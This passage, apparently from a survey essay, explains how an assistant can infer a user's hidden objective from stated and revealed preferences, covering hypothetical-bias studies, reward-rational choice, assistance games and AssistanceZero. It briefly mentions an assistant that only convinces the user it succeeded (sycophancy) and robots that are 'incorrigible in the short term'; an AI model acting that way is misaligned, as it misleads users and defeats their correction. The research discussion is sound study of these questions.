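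In *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, List and Gallet (2001) combined 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated their preferences by a factor of about three on average. A later analysis of 83 comparisons from 28 studies found a median ratio of hypothetical to real payments of only 1.35. A few of those ratios were very large, which raises an average much more than a median. Most people in these studies therefore probably exaggerated modestly, while some methods of asking produced greatly inflated answers.

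How much a person exaggerates matters less to an assistant than whether she exaggerates everything equally. If the traveller triples the value of everything she mentions, her ranking of a direct flight, a window seat and a good meal stays the same. The assistant goes wrong when it weighs those things against real money, or when she exaggerates some of them more than others. List and Gallet found that the exaggeration varied, for instance between public and private goods, so a traveller may overstate her concern about emissions more than her wish for legroom.

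One reply is that instructions to an assistant have consequences. Someone who answers a survey about flights does not have to take one, but Dana will miss meetings if the assistant follows her rule. *Should I State or Should I Show?* built such incentives into its experiment, where participants' bonuses could depend on lotteries that an AI chose by following their written instructions. This reply does not apply to a general profile that a user fills in once and forgets, since she may never notice its bad effects.

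Better questions can also reduce the bias. In *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, Penn and Hu (2018) analysed 131 studies and found that it helps to warn people beforehand that respondents tend to exaggerate, to persuade them that their answers will affect a real decision, or to ask afterwards how certain they are. A warning can have a large effect. The Catalog of Bias describes a study of a rheumatoid arthritis treatment in which people who were warned said they would pay $35 for a faster-acting treatment, while those who were not warned said $255.

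The evidence is mixed on whether more concrete questions reduce bias. Penn and Hu found less bias when people chose between specific options. But Schmidt and Bijmolt (2019) combined 77 studies of what consumers would pay and found that indirect methods, which typically infer a price from hypothetical choices, overstated what people would pay by 10 percentage points more than direct questions did. An assistant should not assume that "would you take this flight or that one?" always gets a more accurate answer than "how much is a direct flight worth to you?"

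The assistant can also check statements against real choices. If a traveller said that three past upgrades were worth $90, $60 and $30 to her, but would actually pay at most $30, $20 and $10, it can divide her next estimate by three. Weights in a statistical model need more care, because each estimate combines the weight with β, which reflects how consistently people choose. The Catalog of Bias reports a study of doctors prescribing treatments for alcohol problems. The estimated weight on a drug's effectiveness was 0.46 in their stated choices and 0.22 in their real ones. The doctors may have exaggerated its importance by a factor of about two, or they may just have chosen less consistently in practice. Dividing each weight by the weight on another feature, such as price, removes β if it affects both equally, and shows whether the trade-off itself has changed.

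Correcting statements in this way treats real choices as the standard, which is reasonable for airline upgrades. But a smoker who says she would pay $500 to quit and keeps buying cigarettes may be exaggerating, or she may be failing to do what she wants. An assistant that divides her figure by three assumes she is exaggerating.

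## The case for treating words and choices as evidence of one hidden objective

An assistant can treat the smoker's $500 and her cigarettes as evidence of a single hidden objective, θ, and look for the θ that best explains both. It then does not have to decide in advance which is the better guide to what she wants. On this view, words and choices matter only as far as they help to distinguish one θ from another.

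The main advantage is that words and choices can fill gaps in each other. Dana can state a prohibition that no record of her choices would contain, and her choices can show a trade-off that she could not put into numbers. The assistant gives an unreliable source less weight but still learns something from it. However, the assistant needs a model of how θ affects what people say and do, and a bad model can lead it to the wrong conclusion.

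### Reward-rational choice

The most general version of this idea comes from Jeon and colleagues, who call it reward-rational choice. They turn a piece of feedback into evidence by specifying the set C of options the person was choosing from, and a grounding function, ψ, which maps each option to an outcome. A reward function r scores outcomes, so it cannot score a sentence or the press of a button until ψ has translated it. The probability that the person gives feedback c is then

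P(c | r) = exp(β·r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β·r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum is over every option c′ in C. This is the logistic choice rule with ψ added. Four kinds of feedback that Dana might give fit the formula as follows.

| Feedback | Options (C) | Outcome that each option stands for (ψ) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison: she picks one of two plans for her week | The two plans | The plan itself |
| Correction: she drags a meeting from seven o'clock to four | Every change she could have made | The assistant's plan, adjusted to fit that change |
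| Switching off: she stops the assistant while it is booking | Stop it or let it continue | The bookings made so far, or all the bookings it was going to make |
| Instruction: "keep my evenings free" | Everything she might have said | An average over all the plans that fit the words |

Comparisons are the simplest case, because Dana sees both options and each one is already an outcome. Corrections are harder. When someone pushes a robot's arm aside, Jeon and colleagues smoothly bend the rest of its planned path to pass through the new position, and treat the whole adjusted path as the person's choice. A scheduling assistant similarly has to judge whether Dana meant to move only this week's meeting or the whole series.

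If Dana switches the assistant off after it has made two of five bookings, it learns that she prefers those two bookings to all five, but not which of the other three she objected to.

The formula shows how strongly Dana's instruction counts against clearing her whole calendar. Suppose "keep my evenings free" fits two plans, one with her usual daytime meetings and one with no meetings at all. The plan she wants is worth 2 to her and the other is worth 0, so an instruction that fits both is worth the average, 1. She could instead have said "cancel everything", which would be worth 0 to her if she wants the daytime meetings and 2 if she wants none. With β = 1, she would choose "keep my evenings free" 73% of the time if she wants the daytime meetings and 27% of the time if she wants none. An assistant that began by thinking the two equally likely should now be 73% confident that she wants the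 daytime meetings.

To combine several pieces of feedback, the assistant multiplies their probabilities:

P(r | all feedback) ∝ P(r) × P(c₁ | r) × P(c₂ | r) × …

Each kind of feedback can have its own options, ψ and β, so the assistant can treat Dana's instructions as more or less reliable than her taps on "accept". The multiplication is valid only if the pieces of feedback are independent once r is known.

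### One utility from survey answers and real choices

Transport researchers combined words and choices this way thirty years earlier. In *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions* (1990), Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa fitted a model to both the actual travel and the stated intentions of commuters. They concluded that the intentions had predictive value once the model corrected for the biases and errors in them.

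Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, set out the method in full. Slightly simplified, it uses one equation for each source:

Real choices: P(a) ∝ exp(θ·x(a) + α·w(a))

Survey answers: P(a) ∝ exp(μ·(θ·x(a) + γ·z(a)))

Here x lists features such as travel time and cost, and their weights, θ, are the same in both equations. The terms in w affect only real choices, while those in z, including survey bias and the appeal of services that do not exist yet, affect only survey answers. The scale μ measures how consistent the survey answers are relative to the real choices, so it has the same role as β. If the survey answers are noisier, μ is below 1.

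Suppose real choices give a weight of −0.6 to an hour of travel and −0.3 to a $10 fare, so an hour is worth $20. If the survey gives −0.3 and −0.15, an hour is still worth $20, and multiplying the real-choice weights by μ = 0.5 gives the survey weights. But if the survey gives −0.3 to both, an hour is worth only $10, and no single value of μ works for both weights. A separate scale can correct for people answering carelessly, but not for people trading time against money differently in a survey.

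The researchers choose all the weights and μ together to make both sets of data as probable as possible. They then forecast with the equation for real choices, adding terms from the survey only for new services.

Morikawa and colleagues applied this to a rail route whose operator was considering more high-grade carriages. Only four of the 26 daily trains had them, at the normal fare, and these were always full. The researchers could not tell from existing journeys how many people would switch to rail if there were more such trains, so they asked bus and car passengers. The combined model predicted that 13 high-grade trains a day would raise rail's share of trips by 3.9 percentage points.

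An hour of travel on business trips was worth about 1,500 yen according to real choices, but 400 yen according to the survey and 560 yen according to the combined model. None of the three models estimated the weight on travel time precisely enough to distinguish it from zero, so the difference between the two sources may be partly chance. The scale μ was 1.33, not significantly different from 1, so the survey answers were about as consistent as the real choices.

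The assumption that people made the same trade-offs in both has less support. The log-likelihood, which measures how well a model fits, was −420.4 for the two separate models together and −427.6 for the combined one. If the trade-offs were the same, a drop that large would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, according to a standard test. The test is only approximate, because it treats several answers from the same person as independent.

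Researchers still use the method. Alsaleh, Farooq and Patterson (2026), in *Mobility Behaviour of Immigrants in Canada*, combined more than 80,000 trips that a phone app recorded for 100 people in Toronto and Montréal with about 622 hypothetical scenarios. The scenarios included new "e-mobility" options, which people seemed to judge on features such as time and cost, without any extra reluctance to use them. But the recorded trips included no e-mobility, so they could not have corrected the results if people exaggerated their openness to it.

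### Experiments with mixed feedback

Most experiments that train machines on more than one kind of feedback have used simulated people. Jeon and colleagues describe a case that comes close to combining words with choices. A designer wrote a reward function for a robot arm that worked well in two training settings. Many other reward functions would have produced the same behaviour there, but some of them would have led the arm too close to a person in new settings. The designer then improved one of the robot's paths and compared two others. Every reward function that fitted all this feedback led to the right path in both the training settings and the new ones.

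They also let a simulated robot choose which kind of feedback to request. Demonstrations were most useful at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better for fine-tuning later. A robot that could ask for both learned a more accurate reward function than one that used only demonstrations, and reached that accuracy with fewer requests than one that used only comparisons.

Later results are more mixed. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) used ten environments to simulate six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and descriptions of how good certain kinds of situation are. Descriptions generally worked best, but demonstrations did better in a swimming task. When the researchers added errors, reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy than those trained on descriptions.

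They then combined all six kinds by averaging the predictions of six separately trained reward models. In a simulated running task, this matched the best single kind of feedback. In a walking task, it did no better than the average single kind, and sometimes worse. They also tried giving more weight to reward models with more certain predictions, but the certainty estimates may have been poorly calibrated. Jeon and colleagues propose multiplying the probabilities of the feedback, which is different from averaging finished reward models. The experiment shows that pooling feedback can fail to help, but it does not test their full method.

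*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops from a simulated expert who never made mistakes. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations ruled out the most reward functions, because each one shows that the expert's choice is at least as good as many alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out the most, because they can rank any two courses of action, including two bad ones, whereas a demonstration shows only that the best course is at least as good as the others.

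They also prove that even unlimited feedback from a single environment can leave several reward functions possible. In their experiments, a program chose which environments and pieces of feedback to use, and the learner then acted in ten new environments. Combining demonstrations with another kind of feedback led to almost no loss of reward. But in the simpler of the two test worlds, each kind of feedback alone led to no loss when the program chose the environments well. Varied situations therefore seem to have mattered more than varied feedback. Similarly, an assistant that has seen only invitations from Dana's manager might learn more from one invitation from a junior colleague than from Dana's ratings and edits of the manager's invitations.

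In all these experiments, the researchers generated the feedback from one known reward function, sometimes with random errors. The results show how well a machine can recover a single objective when there is one, but not whether a real person's words and choices come from a single objective.

### Dana's case in numbers

Suppose the assistant initially assigns equal probability to two hypotheses about Dana. Under E, her evenings matter more to her than her career, and under C, her career matters more.

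She would say "keep my evenings free" with probability 0.8 under E and 0.4 under C. Even a Dana who cared more about her career might say it, perhaps because she likes being someone who guards her evenings. The instruction is twice as likely under E as under C, so the odds go from 1:1 to 2:1 and the probability of E rises to 0.67.

She then accepts three evening meetings. Suppose accepting one is worth −1 to her under E and +1 under C, refusing is worth 0, and β is 0.5. The logistic rule gives

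P(accept | E) = exp(−0.5) / (exp(−0.5) + 1) = 0.38

P(accept | C) = exp(0.5) / (exp(0.5) + 1) = 0.62

Each acceptance multiplies the odds for E by 0.38/0.62, or about 0.61, so three acceptances multiply them by about 0.22. This lowers the odds from 2:1 to 0.45:1 and the probability of E to 0.31. The assistant should conclude that Dana's career probably matters more to her.

But her manager sent the invitations, and she may find it embarrassing to refuse. Suppose the embarrassment lowers the value of refusing by 4 under both hypotheses. Accepting is then better than refusing by 3 under E and by 5 under C, so she is likely to accept either way.

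| | P(accept), E | P(accept), C | Odds for E after three acceptances | P(E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing costs nothing | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.45:1 | 0.31 |
| Refusing costs 4 in embarrassment | 0.82 | 0.92 | 1.38:1 | 0.58 |

When the model includes embarrassment, the same instruction and the same three acceptances lead to the opposite conclusion. The embarrassment is equally strong under both hypotheses, so it does not favour either directly. But it gives Dana a reason to accept regardless of what she values, which makes her acceptances much weaker evidence.

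An assistant that doesn't know whether refusing embarrasses her could start by giving the two models equal weight. The probability of E would then be 0.54, close to its initial value. It is harder to determine whether more data could distinguish the two models.

### The assumption of one stable objective

The calculation treats Dana's instruction and her acceptances as evidence of the same θ. If a new project changed her priorities between the two, there is no single θ to infer. The assistant could allow θ to change and give old evidence less weight, but it would need to know how quickly her priorities change.

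Even at a single moment, words and choices may not follow from the same values in the same way. In *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025) object that earlier methods for combining the two rely on strong assumptions about how they are related. Their own method requires only that the same personal characteristics influence both. In their example, one job-seeker says there is a 90% chance she would accept a job in every scenario, while another says 90% when the wage is high and 10% otherwise. Both may exaggerate their willingness to work, but their answers still show that they differ in how much they care about the wage. A researcher can therefore use the answers to group similar people, then look at what each group did.

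Méango and colleagues tested this on retirement decisions, using an American survey that asked people under 65 how likely they were to be working in two years if their health was good, and how likely if it was poor. Their answers implied that poor health would raise the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Estimates from what people actually did two years later were smaller, and estimates that combined both kinds of data were close to these smaller ones. This suggests that the answers exaggerated the effect of poor health.

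An assistant could use Dana's instruction in the same way, by looking at what other users did after giving instructions like hers. This would need weaker assumptions than a shared θ, but it would predict whether she will accept the next meeting, not whether she would be better off without it.

### The assumption of known noise

The result also depends on β, even if refusing has no downside for Dana. With β = 0.1, the three acceptances leave the probability of E at 0.60. With β = 1, they reduce it to 0.09. The conclusion changes at about β = 0.23, and the assistant can't tell from Dana's calendar whether her β is above or below that value. Transport researchers can estimate μ because they assume that both sources share the same weights, but they learn only how noisy the survey is relative to real choices. According to Alsaleh and colleagues, a 2002 study by Bhat and Castelar showed that ignoring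 this difference in noise can bias the estimates.

Choosing a lower β to allow for embarrassment would make Dana's acceptances count for less, but it would describe her behaviour wrongly. As β falls, the share of invitations the rule predicts she will accept moves towards half, whereas embarrassment makes her accept nearly all of them. Jeon and colleagues mention that the model can include other things a person cares about while giving feedback, such as the effort it takes. The assistant could include embarrassment in the same way, but only if it knew to look for it.

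The calculation also assumes that Dana made three separate decisions. *Combining RP and SP data* points out that joint estimation methods have made the same assumption, although it is not strictly valid when one person answers a series of survey questions. If Dana decided once to accept whatever came in that day and then tapped "accept" three times, her taps should count as one choice. With β = 0.5 and no embarrassment, the probability of E would be 0.55, so the assistant would still think her evenings probably matter more.

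### The assumption of known options

The assistant also has to know what Dana was choosing between. Suppose it believes she could have moved each meeting to noon, and that this would have been worth +1 to her under either hypothesis. Accepting an evening meeting then looks like a stronger sign that she doesn't mind working in the evening, and three acceptances reduce the probability of E to 0.19 instead of 0.31. If she didn't know noon was available, the assistant has drawn a conclusion from an option she never considered. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk for every kind of feedback in which the options are implicit.

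The options may also include other kinds of feedback. Dana could have deleted her instruction when she accepted the meetings, so leaving it in place might be a sign that she still wants it. Jeon and colleagues tested this reasoning in a simulation where a person could either correct a robot's path or switch the robot off. In one layout, every correction led through lava. When the person switched the robot off, a robot that also considered why the person had not corrected it became more confident that the person wanted it to avoid lava.

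This helped when the simulated person chose carefully between the two kinds of feedback. When she chose at random, the robot still treated her choice as evidence of what she wanted and learned a worse reward function. Dana may likewise have left her instruction in place only because she forgot about it. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

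## Learning what a person wants while working with them

In the calculations so far, Dana does not know that the assistant is learning from her. But if she knows that accepting one evening meeting will lead the assistant to offer ten more, she has a reason to decline a meeting she would otherwise have accepted. Besides watching her, the assistant can ask a question, or make one booking and see how she reacts before making the rest.

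### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this relationship as a game between a person and a machine, now usually called an assistance game.

| Part of the game | In Dana's case |
|---|---|
| State, s | Her calendar and the invitations waiting for an answer |
| Her actions, aᴴ | Accept, decline, move a meeting, write an instruction |
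| The machine's actions, aᴿ | Book, decline, suggest another time, ask, wait |
| Hidden objective, θ | Her weights on rest, her colleagues' convenience and her project |
| Reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | How good the result is by her standards |
| Starting belief, P₀ | How likely each θ is before she has done anything |

In each round, both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. Only Dana knows θ. Both players try to maximize the same total:

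E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ)]

Here t counts the rounds, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less.

In an assistance game, the robot and the person share a reward function, so the robot scores well when the person gets what she wants. A robot that watches her head for the coffee machine every morning should learn that she wants coffee, but it shouldn't start wanting it for itself.

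This gives the machine a reason to learn θ and the person a reason to teach it, so nobody has to add a separate reward for asking questions. Dana's assistant should ask about evening meetings if the likely improvement in its later bookings outweighs the bother of interrupting her.

Solving the game means finding a strategy for each player. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this is equivalent to a planning problem for a single decision-maker who can't see everything, known as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This decision-maker is an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except θ. In each round, the coordinator gives the machine an action and gives Dana a rule that says what to do for each θ she might have. The coordinator then infers from her action which values of θ are still plausible. Because θ is the only hidden information in the game, there is always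 a best pair of strategies that depends only on the current state and the machine's belief about θ, so the machine does not need to remember how it arrived at that belief.

This solution assumes that Dana and the machine can agree on their strategies in advance, which real users and assistants rarely do.

### Paperclips and staples

An example from the same paper shows why people act differently when a machine is learning from them. A woman needs paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The machine starts by assigning equal probability to every value of θ. She first makes two items while the machine watches. The machine then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

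If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips if θ were above 0.5, two staples if it were below, and one of each only if it were exactly 0.5. Suppose the machine expects her to act this way. When it sees two paperclips, it concludes that θ is between 0.5 and 1, so 0.75 on average, and makes 90 paperclips. When it sees one of each, it makes 50 of each.

Now suppose that θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips.

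| She makes | Value of her two items | The machine makes | Value of its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | 1.04 | 90 paperclips | 46.8 | 47.84 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

Making one of each gives her 0.04 less now but 3.2 more later. For any θ, making two paperclips gives a total of 92θ, two staples 92(1 − θ), and one of each 51. She should therefore make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554.

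The machine's responses are still the best ones once it knows that she does this. If she chooses one of each, it can now infer that θ is in that range, with an average of 0.5. If she chooses two paperclips, it can infer that θ averages about 0.78. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, so the two strategies form an equilibrium.

The woman makes her choice partly to signal what she wants. An observer who took it as an ordinary choice would conclude that she values paperclips and staples equally, when she prefers paperclips. In this example, signalling matters only when θ is near the middle of its range, so averaged over all values of θ, it raises her total only slightly, from 69 to about 69.3.

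Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found larger differences in a simulated navigation task. A simulated person steered a robot around a map, and the robot then had to find its own way from a random starting point. A person acting as if alone went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, which taught the robot little about the rest of the map. A person trying to teach also visited the second-best place. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the teaching demonstrations led the robot to more accurate estimates of the rewards and better routes. The robot did best when it assumed the person was fairly reliable but not perfect. If it assumed perfection, many different reward functions predicted the same path, so the person could not show the robot which one was right.

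### Pragmatic-pedagogic reasoning

Dana's best action depends on how the assistant will interpret it, which depends on what the assistant expects her to do, and so on without end. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, avoid this regress by looking for a way of acting and a way of interpreting that fit each other. The person is pedagogic, meaning she considers what her actions will teach the robot. The robot is pragmatic, meaning it interprets her actions as those of someone who knows it is learning, much as a listener works out what a speaker meant from what she chose to say.

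They model the person with the logistic choice rule:

P(a | θ, b) ∝ exp(β·Q(a, b; θ))

Here b is the robot's current belief, and Q is the total reward the pair can expect after she takes action a. In standard inverse reinforcement learning, the value of an action does not depend on b, because the person acts as if nobody were learning from her. A robot that interprets her this way is called literal.

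Fisac and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example set in a kitchen. A woman wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. Both dishes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. Salad also needs spinach, and for soup the robot has to purée the tomatoes. On her second turn, the woman does nothing. A literal robot learns too little from her inaction and fails to make the soup. A pragmatic robot reasons that she would have added the spinach if she had wanted salad, so she must want soup.

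The researchers then calculated how often the pair would cook the right dish when there were four recipes.

| How reliably the person chooses | Literal robot, person acts as if alone | Pragmatic robot, person teaches |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly | 71% | 100% |

Teaching helps little when the person makes many mistakes, because the robot can't distinguish her signals from her errors. These figures also assume that the person behaves exactly as the robot expects.

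Another difficulty is that several conventions may work equally well. Suppose a person can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. It is natural for the red button to mean the red object, but the opposite would work just as well if both sides followed it. People tend to settle on the obvious convention, and Fisac and colleagues think robots will need to do the same. For Dana, declining one meeting could mean "no more evening meetings" or "not this client", and she can't tell from theory alone which of these the assistant will understand.

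### Faster solutions

Finding these strategies takes a lot of computation. In the original planning problem, the coordinator has to consider every rule it could give the person. If she has four possible actions and might want any of five recipes, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 rules, and each additional recipe multiplies that number by four.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that most of these rules are unnecessary. The person knows what she wants, so once the program has a candidate plan for the robot, it can calculate her best response for each recipe directly. It then only has to search through the robot's plans. With two ingredients and three recipes, this reduced the time to solve the game from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four recipes, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one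 took 0.16 seconds. The new method also drops the assumption that the person always takes the best action. It needs only a model of how her choices depend on the value of her options, such as the logistic rule.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify an even easier class of games, in which a single action by the person can show the robot exactly what she wants. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The person wants one of two Tetris shapes. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, while the tall one needs one at the side and one on top.

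Suppose the robot initially gives the wide shape a probability of b, and the person puts her block at the side. If she wants the wide shape, this is her only good move. If she wants the tall shape, it is one of two equally good moves, so a literal robot expects her to make it half the time. Its belief in the wide shape becomes

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

If b is 0.2, this is only 0.33. The robot still infers that she probably wants the tall shape, so it completes that shape by putting its block on top. If she puts her own block on top instead, the robot completes the tall shape by adding one at the side. Whenever b is below one third, someone who wants the wide shape cannot get it, whatever she does. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot incorrigible in the short term.

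A pragmatic robot reaches a different conclusion in four steps.

1. A person acting as if alone would put her block in any place that suits her shape.
2. A literal robot would interpret her on that assumption. It would be certain about the tall shape if she built on top, but unsure if she built at the side.
3. A person who anticipated this would build on top if she wanted the tall shape, because that is just as good a move and removes the doubt.
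4. A block at the side therefore means that she wants the wide shape.

If the person reasons perfectly, the robot becomes certain after one move, whatever it believed before. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible strategies if each goal has its own action and taking that action doesn't reduce the person's payoff. The paperclip game fails both conditions, because three actions cannot distinguish every value of θ and making one of each item slightly reduces the payoff.

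They tested the method by calculating the robot's beliefs for different starting beliefs and values of β, without human participants. The result depends heavily on how reliable the person is. In one example, b is 0.2 and the literal robot she imagines has β = 1. If her own β is 5, putting her block at the side raises the pragmatic robot's belief in the wide shape to 71%, which is enough for it to build the right shape. If her β is 1, the belief rises only to 31%, and the robot still builds the tall one.

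### AssistanceZero

Kitchens with a few recipes are much simpler than the tasks people give an assistant. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) report the first method that solves large assistance games, which they test in the building game Minecraft. A person has a plan of the house they want to build, but the assistant can't see the plan, and the two can't talk. The building area measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with ten types of block (including air), which allows for about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies. The pair gains 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and loses 1 for each incorrect one.

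The researchers first trained the assistant with PPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning in which it learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. It mostly learned to do nothing. An assistant that doesn't know the plan usually puts blocks in the wrong place, so early in training it learned mainly that building loses points. Even after the researchers adjusted the rewards and training, the best version built only 7% of the house.

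AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess by looking ahead through possible moves. AlphaZero can do this because it knows the rules and what counts as winning. An assistant knows neither what its partner will do next nor what the finished house should look like, so AssistanceZero trains a neural network to produce four outputs:

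- which actions look promising
- how much reward to expect from the current position
- how likely each type of block is at each location in the finished house
- what the person will probably do next

The network's third output is a belief about θ. The network learns to form this belief by playing thousands of games with a simulated person, in which the researchers know the goal, and it is updated after each batch of games. The program uses the network's predictions to simulate what would follow from different actions, and chooses the action that does best on average.

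In a first test, the simulated person was a model trained to imitate human players. Working alone, it completed 71% of the house with 200 placements and removals. When it worked with AssistanceZero, the two completed 80% of the house. The simulated person needed only 158 actions, and the assistant built 27% of the house.

For the main comparison, the researchers used a more realistic simulated person and two other assistants. They trained the first to predict what a person would do next, as a code-completion tool does, and to act only when it was confident. They made the second by training the first further to imitate a human expert who had helped people build, much as chatbots are trained at one stage to imitate answers written by people.

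| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the simulated person about 65 actions. The other two saved four or five.

Sixteen people then each built a house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human player, in varying order and without being told which assistant was which. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from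 corrections. If they removed one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the rest.

The study shows that an assistant can infer a complicated goal from actions alone, quickly enough to be useful. But the researchers didn't compare it with an assistant trained on human ratings of its behaviour, which is the usual final stage of training for chatbots. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that such ratings are hard to collect in Minecraft, because more than half of an assistant's actions are usually movement and it is hard to say whether a step left was better than a step up. The researchers also gave each participant a fixed plan to build, so participants had no conflicting wishes and no reason to change their minds. The experiment therefore can't show how the method would handle someone like Dana.

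Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that developers could train chatbots in a similar way. The moves would be chat messages, so words and deeds would both be actions in the same game. One language model would play a user with a task that the assistant has to discover, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. An assistant that only convinced the user it had succeeded would get a low score. This would reduce the incentive for sycophancy, as long as the task description captured what a real user would want.

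### When people do not act as the model expects

A pragmatic robot may misunderstand someone who isn't trying to teach it. In the block-building task, suppose 20% of people want the wide shape and 80% want the tall one, and the robot knows this. A literal robot always ends up building the tall shape, so it is right 80% of the time. A pragmatic robot is always right if everyone teaches. But if nobody does, half of those who want the tall shape put their block at the side, because that move is equally good for them, and the robot then builds the wide shape. It is therefore right only 60% of the time. The pragmatic robot does better than the literal one only if more than half of the people who want the tall shape are teaching.

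Malik and colleagues examined such mismatches in their kitchen task, with four recipes and simulated people. The ranges depend on whether the robot expected the person to make errors.

| What the person does | Success with a pragmatic robot | Success with a literal robot |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches, no errors | 100% | 75–100% |
| Teaches, some errors | 96–97% | 75–97% |
| Acts as if alone, no errors | 69–74% | 67–70% |
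| Acts as if alone, some errors | 36–41% | 38–48% |

Here the person's behaviour mattered much more than the robot's. People who taught did well even with some literal robots. A robot that wrongly expected to be taught did at most about 12 percentage points worse, though the block-building example shows that the drop can be larger in other tasks.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more strongly to what a person does, even if its model of her is inaccurate, which gives her more control over the result. This helps someone who notices the robot going wrong and tries to correct it, but it is less helpful to someone who doesn't know that the robot will treat putting a block at the side as a request.

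There is little experimental evidence on how often people teach. Malik and colleagues had 12 people cook with both kinds of virtual robot in what they call a very preliminary pilot. The pragmatic robot was clearly more successful only in the hardest case, when there were five possible recipes, and its advantage across all tasks could have been due to chance. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it. Many said they behaved much the same way with both robots, and one had chosen ingredients "to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible". This suggests that people may teach without being asked to. But the researchers had told participants which robot was designed on the assumption that people would teach it, and ten of the 12 had a technical background.

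Another reply is to learn how people behave from data instead of assuming it. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of a human builder. Two assumed that people act nearly optimally, and one of these approximated the logistic rule. Both predicted real players' actions badly and built much too fast, finishing at least 96% of a house in five minutes, when real people had finished 42%. Assistants trained with them performed worst when paired with other simulated people. Models that only imitated recorded players predicted individual actions well but built too slowly because their small errors added up. Models that combined imitation with planning finished 40–44% in five minutes, and training with them produced the best assistants.

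The recordings covered just 18 building sessions by five people, so this approach does not always need much data. But the researchers knew which house each player was trying to build. Nobody has recorded Dana's θ alongside her acceptances, so a developer would have to find out what she values before learning how her choices depend on it.

### When several people share one assistant

Assistance games also assume that the machine serves one person. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when it serves several people who want different things. The machine tries to do what is best for the group, but each person wants it to do what is best for her, so she may have a reason to mislead it.

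Suppose Dana and her manager share a scheduling assistant. It counts how many evening meetings each of them accepts per week and then schedules the average. Dana would like two and her manager would like four. If both act honestly, they get three. If Dana accepts none while the assistant is learning, the average is two, which is what she wants. The manager can respond by accepting six, which brings the average back to three but leaves the assistant wrong about what each of them wants.

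A better rule for combining their preferences would not fully solve the problem. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem about voting that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973. Ideally, each person would have a strategy that was best for her whatever the others did, so nobody would gain by trying to predict the others. If the rule involves no chance, this is possible only if the machine chooses between just two outcomes or one person decides everything. The result applies when people care much more about what the machine does later than about what happens while it is learning.

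The researchers also tested a shared version of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns one reward function from two people's paths across a grid. The second person did best by taking the path she preferred when the two wanted similar things, but when they wanted different things, a program found a misleading path that served her better.

Fickinger and colleagues reply that people can lose out by making misleading choices. While Dana is refusing every evening meeting, she misses the two a week that she wants. They analyse a setting in which each person repeatedly picks from a list of options and gets what she picks. The machine then chooses once for everyone by taking the most common favourite. If the best option is worth less than C to each person and beats her next best by more than ε, honesty is her best strategy once she has made more than 2C/ε picks. With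 C = 1 and ε = 0.1, that means more than 20 picks. But people have much more to gain from misleading an assistant that learns for a month and then manages calendars for years.

This gives choices an advantage over words, since people can announce a false preference without giving anything up. Fickinger and colleagues compare the two when three people vote on three options and the machine spends as long acting as it does learning. Whenever someone could gain by choosing dishonestly, she could also gain by announcing a false preference. In another ninth of all possible situations, only a false announcement would help her.

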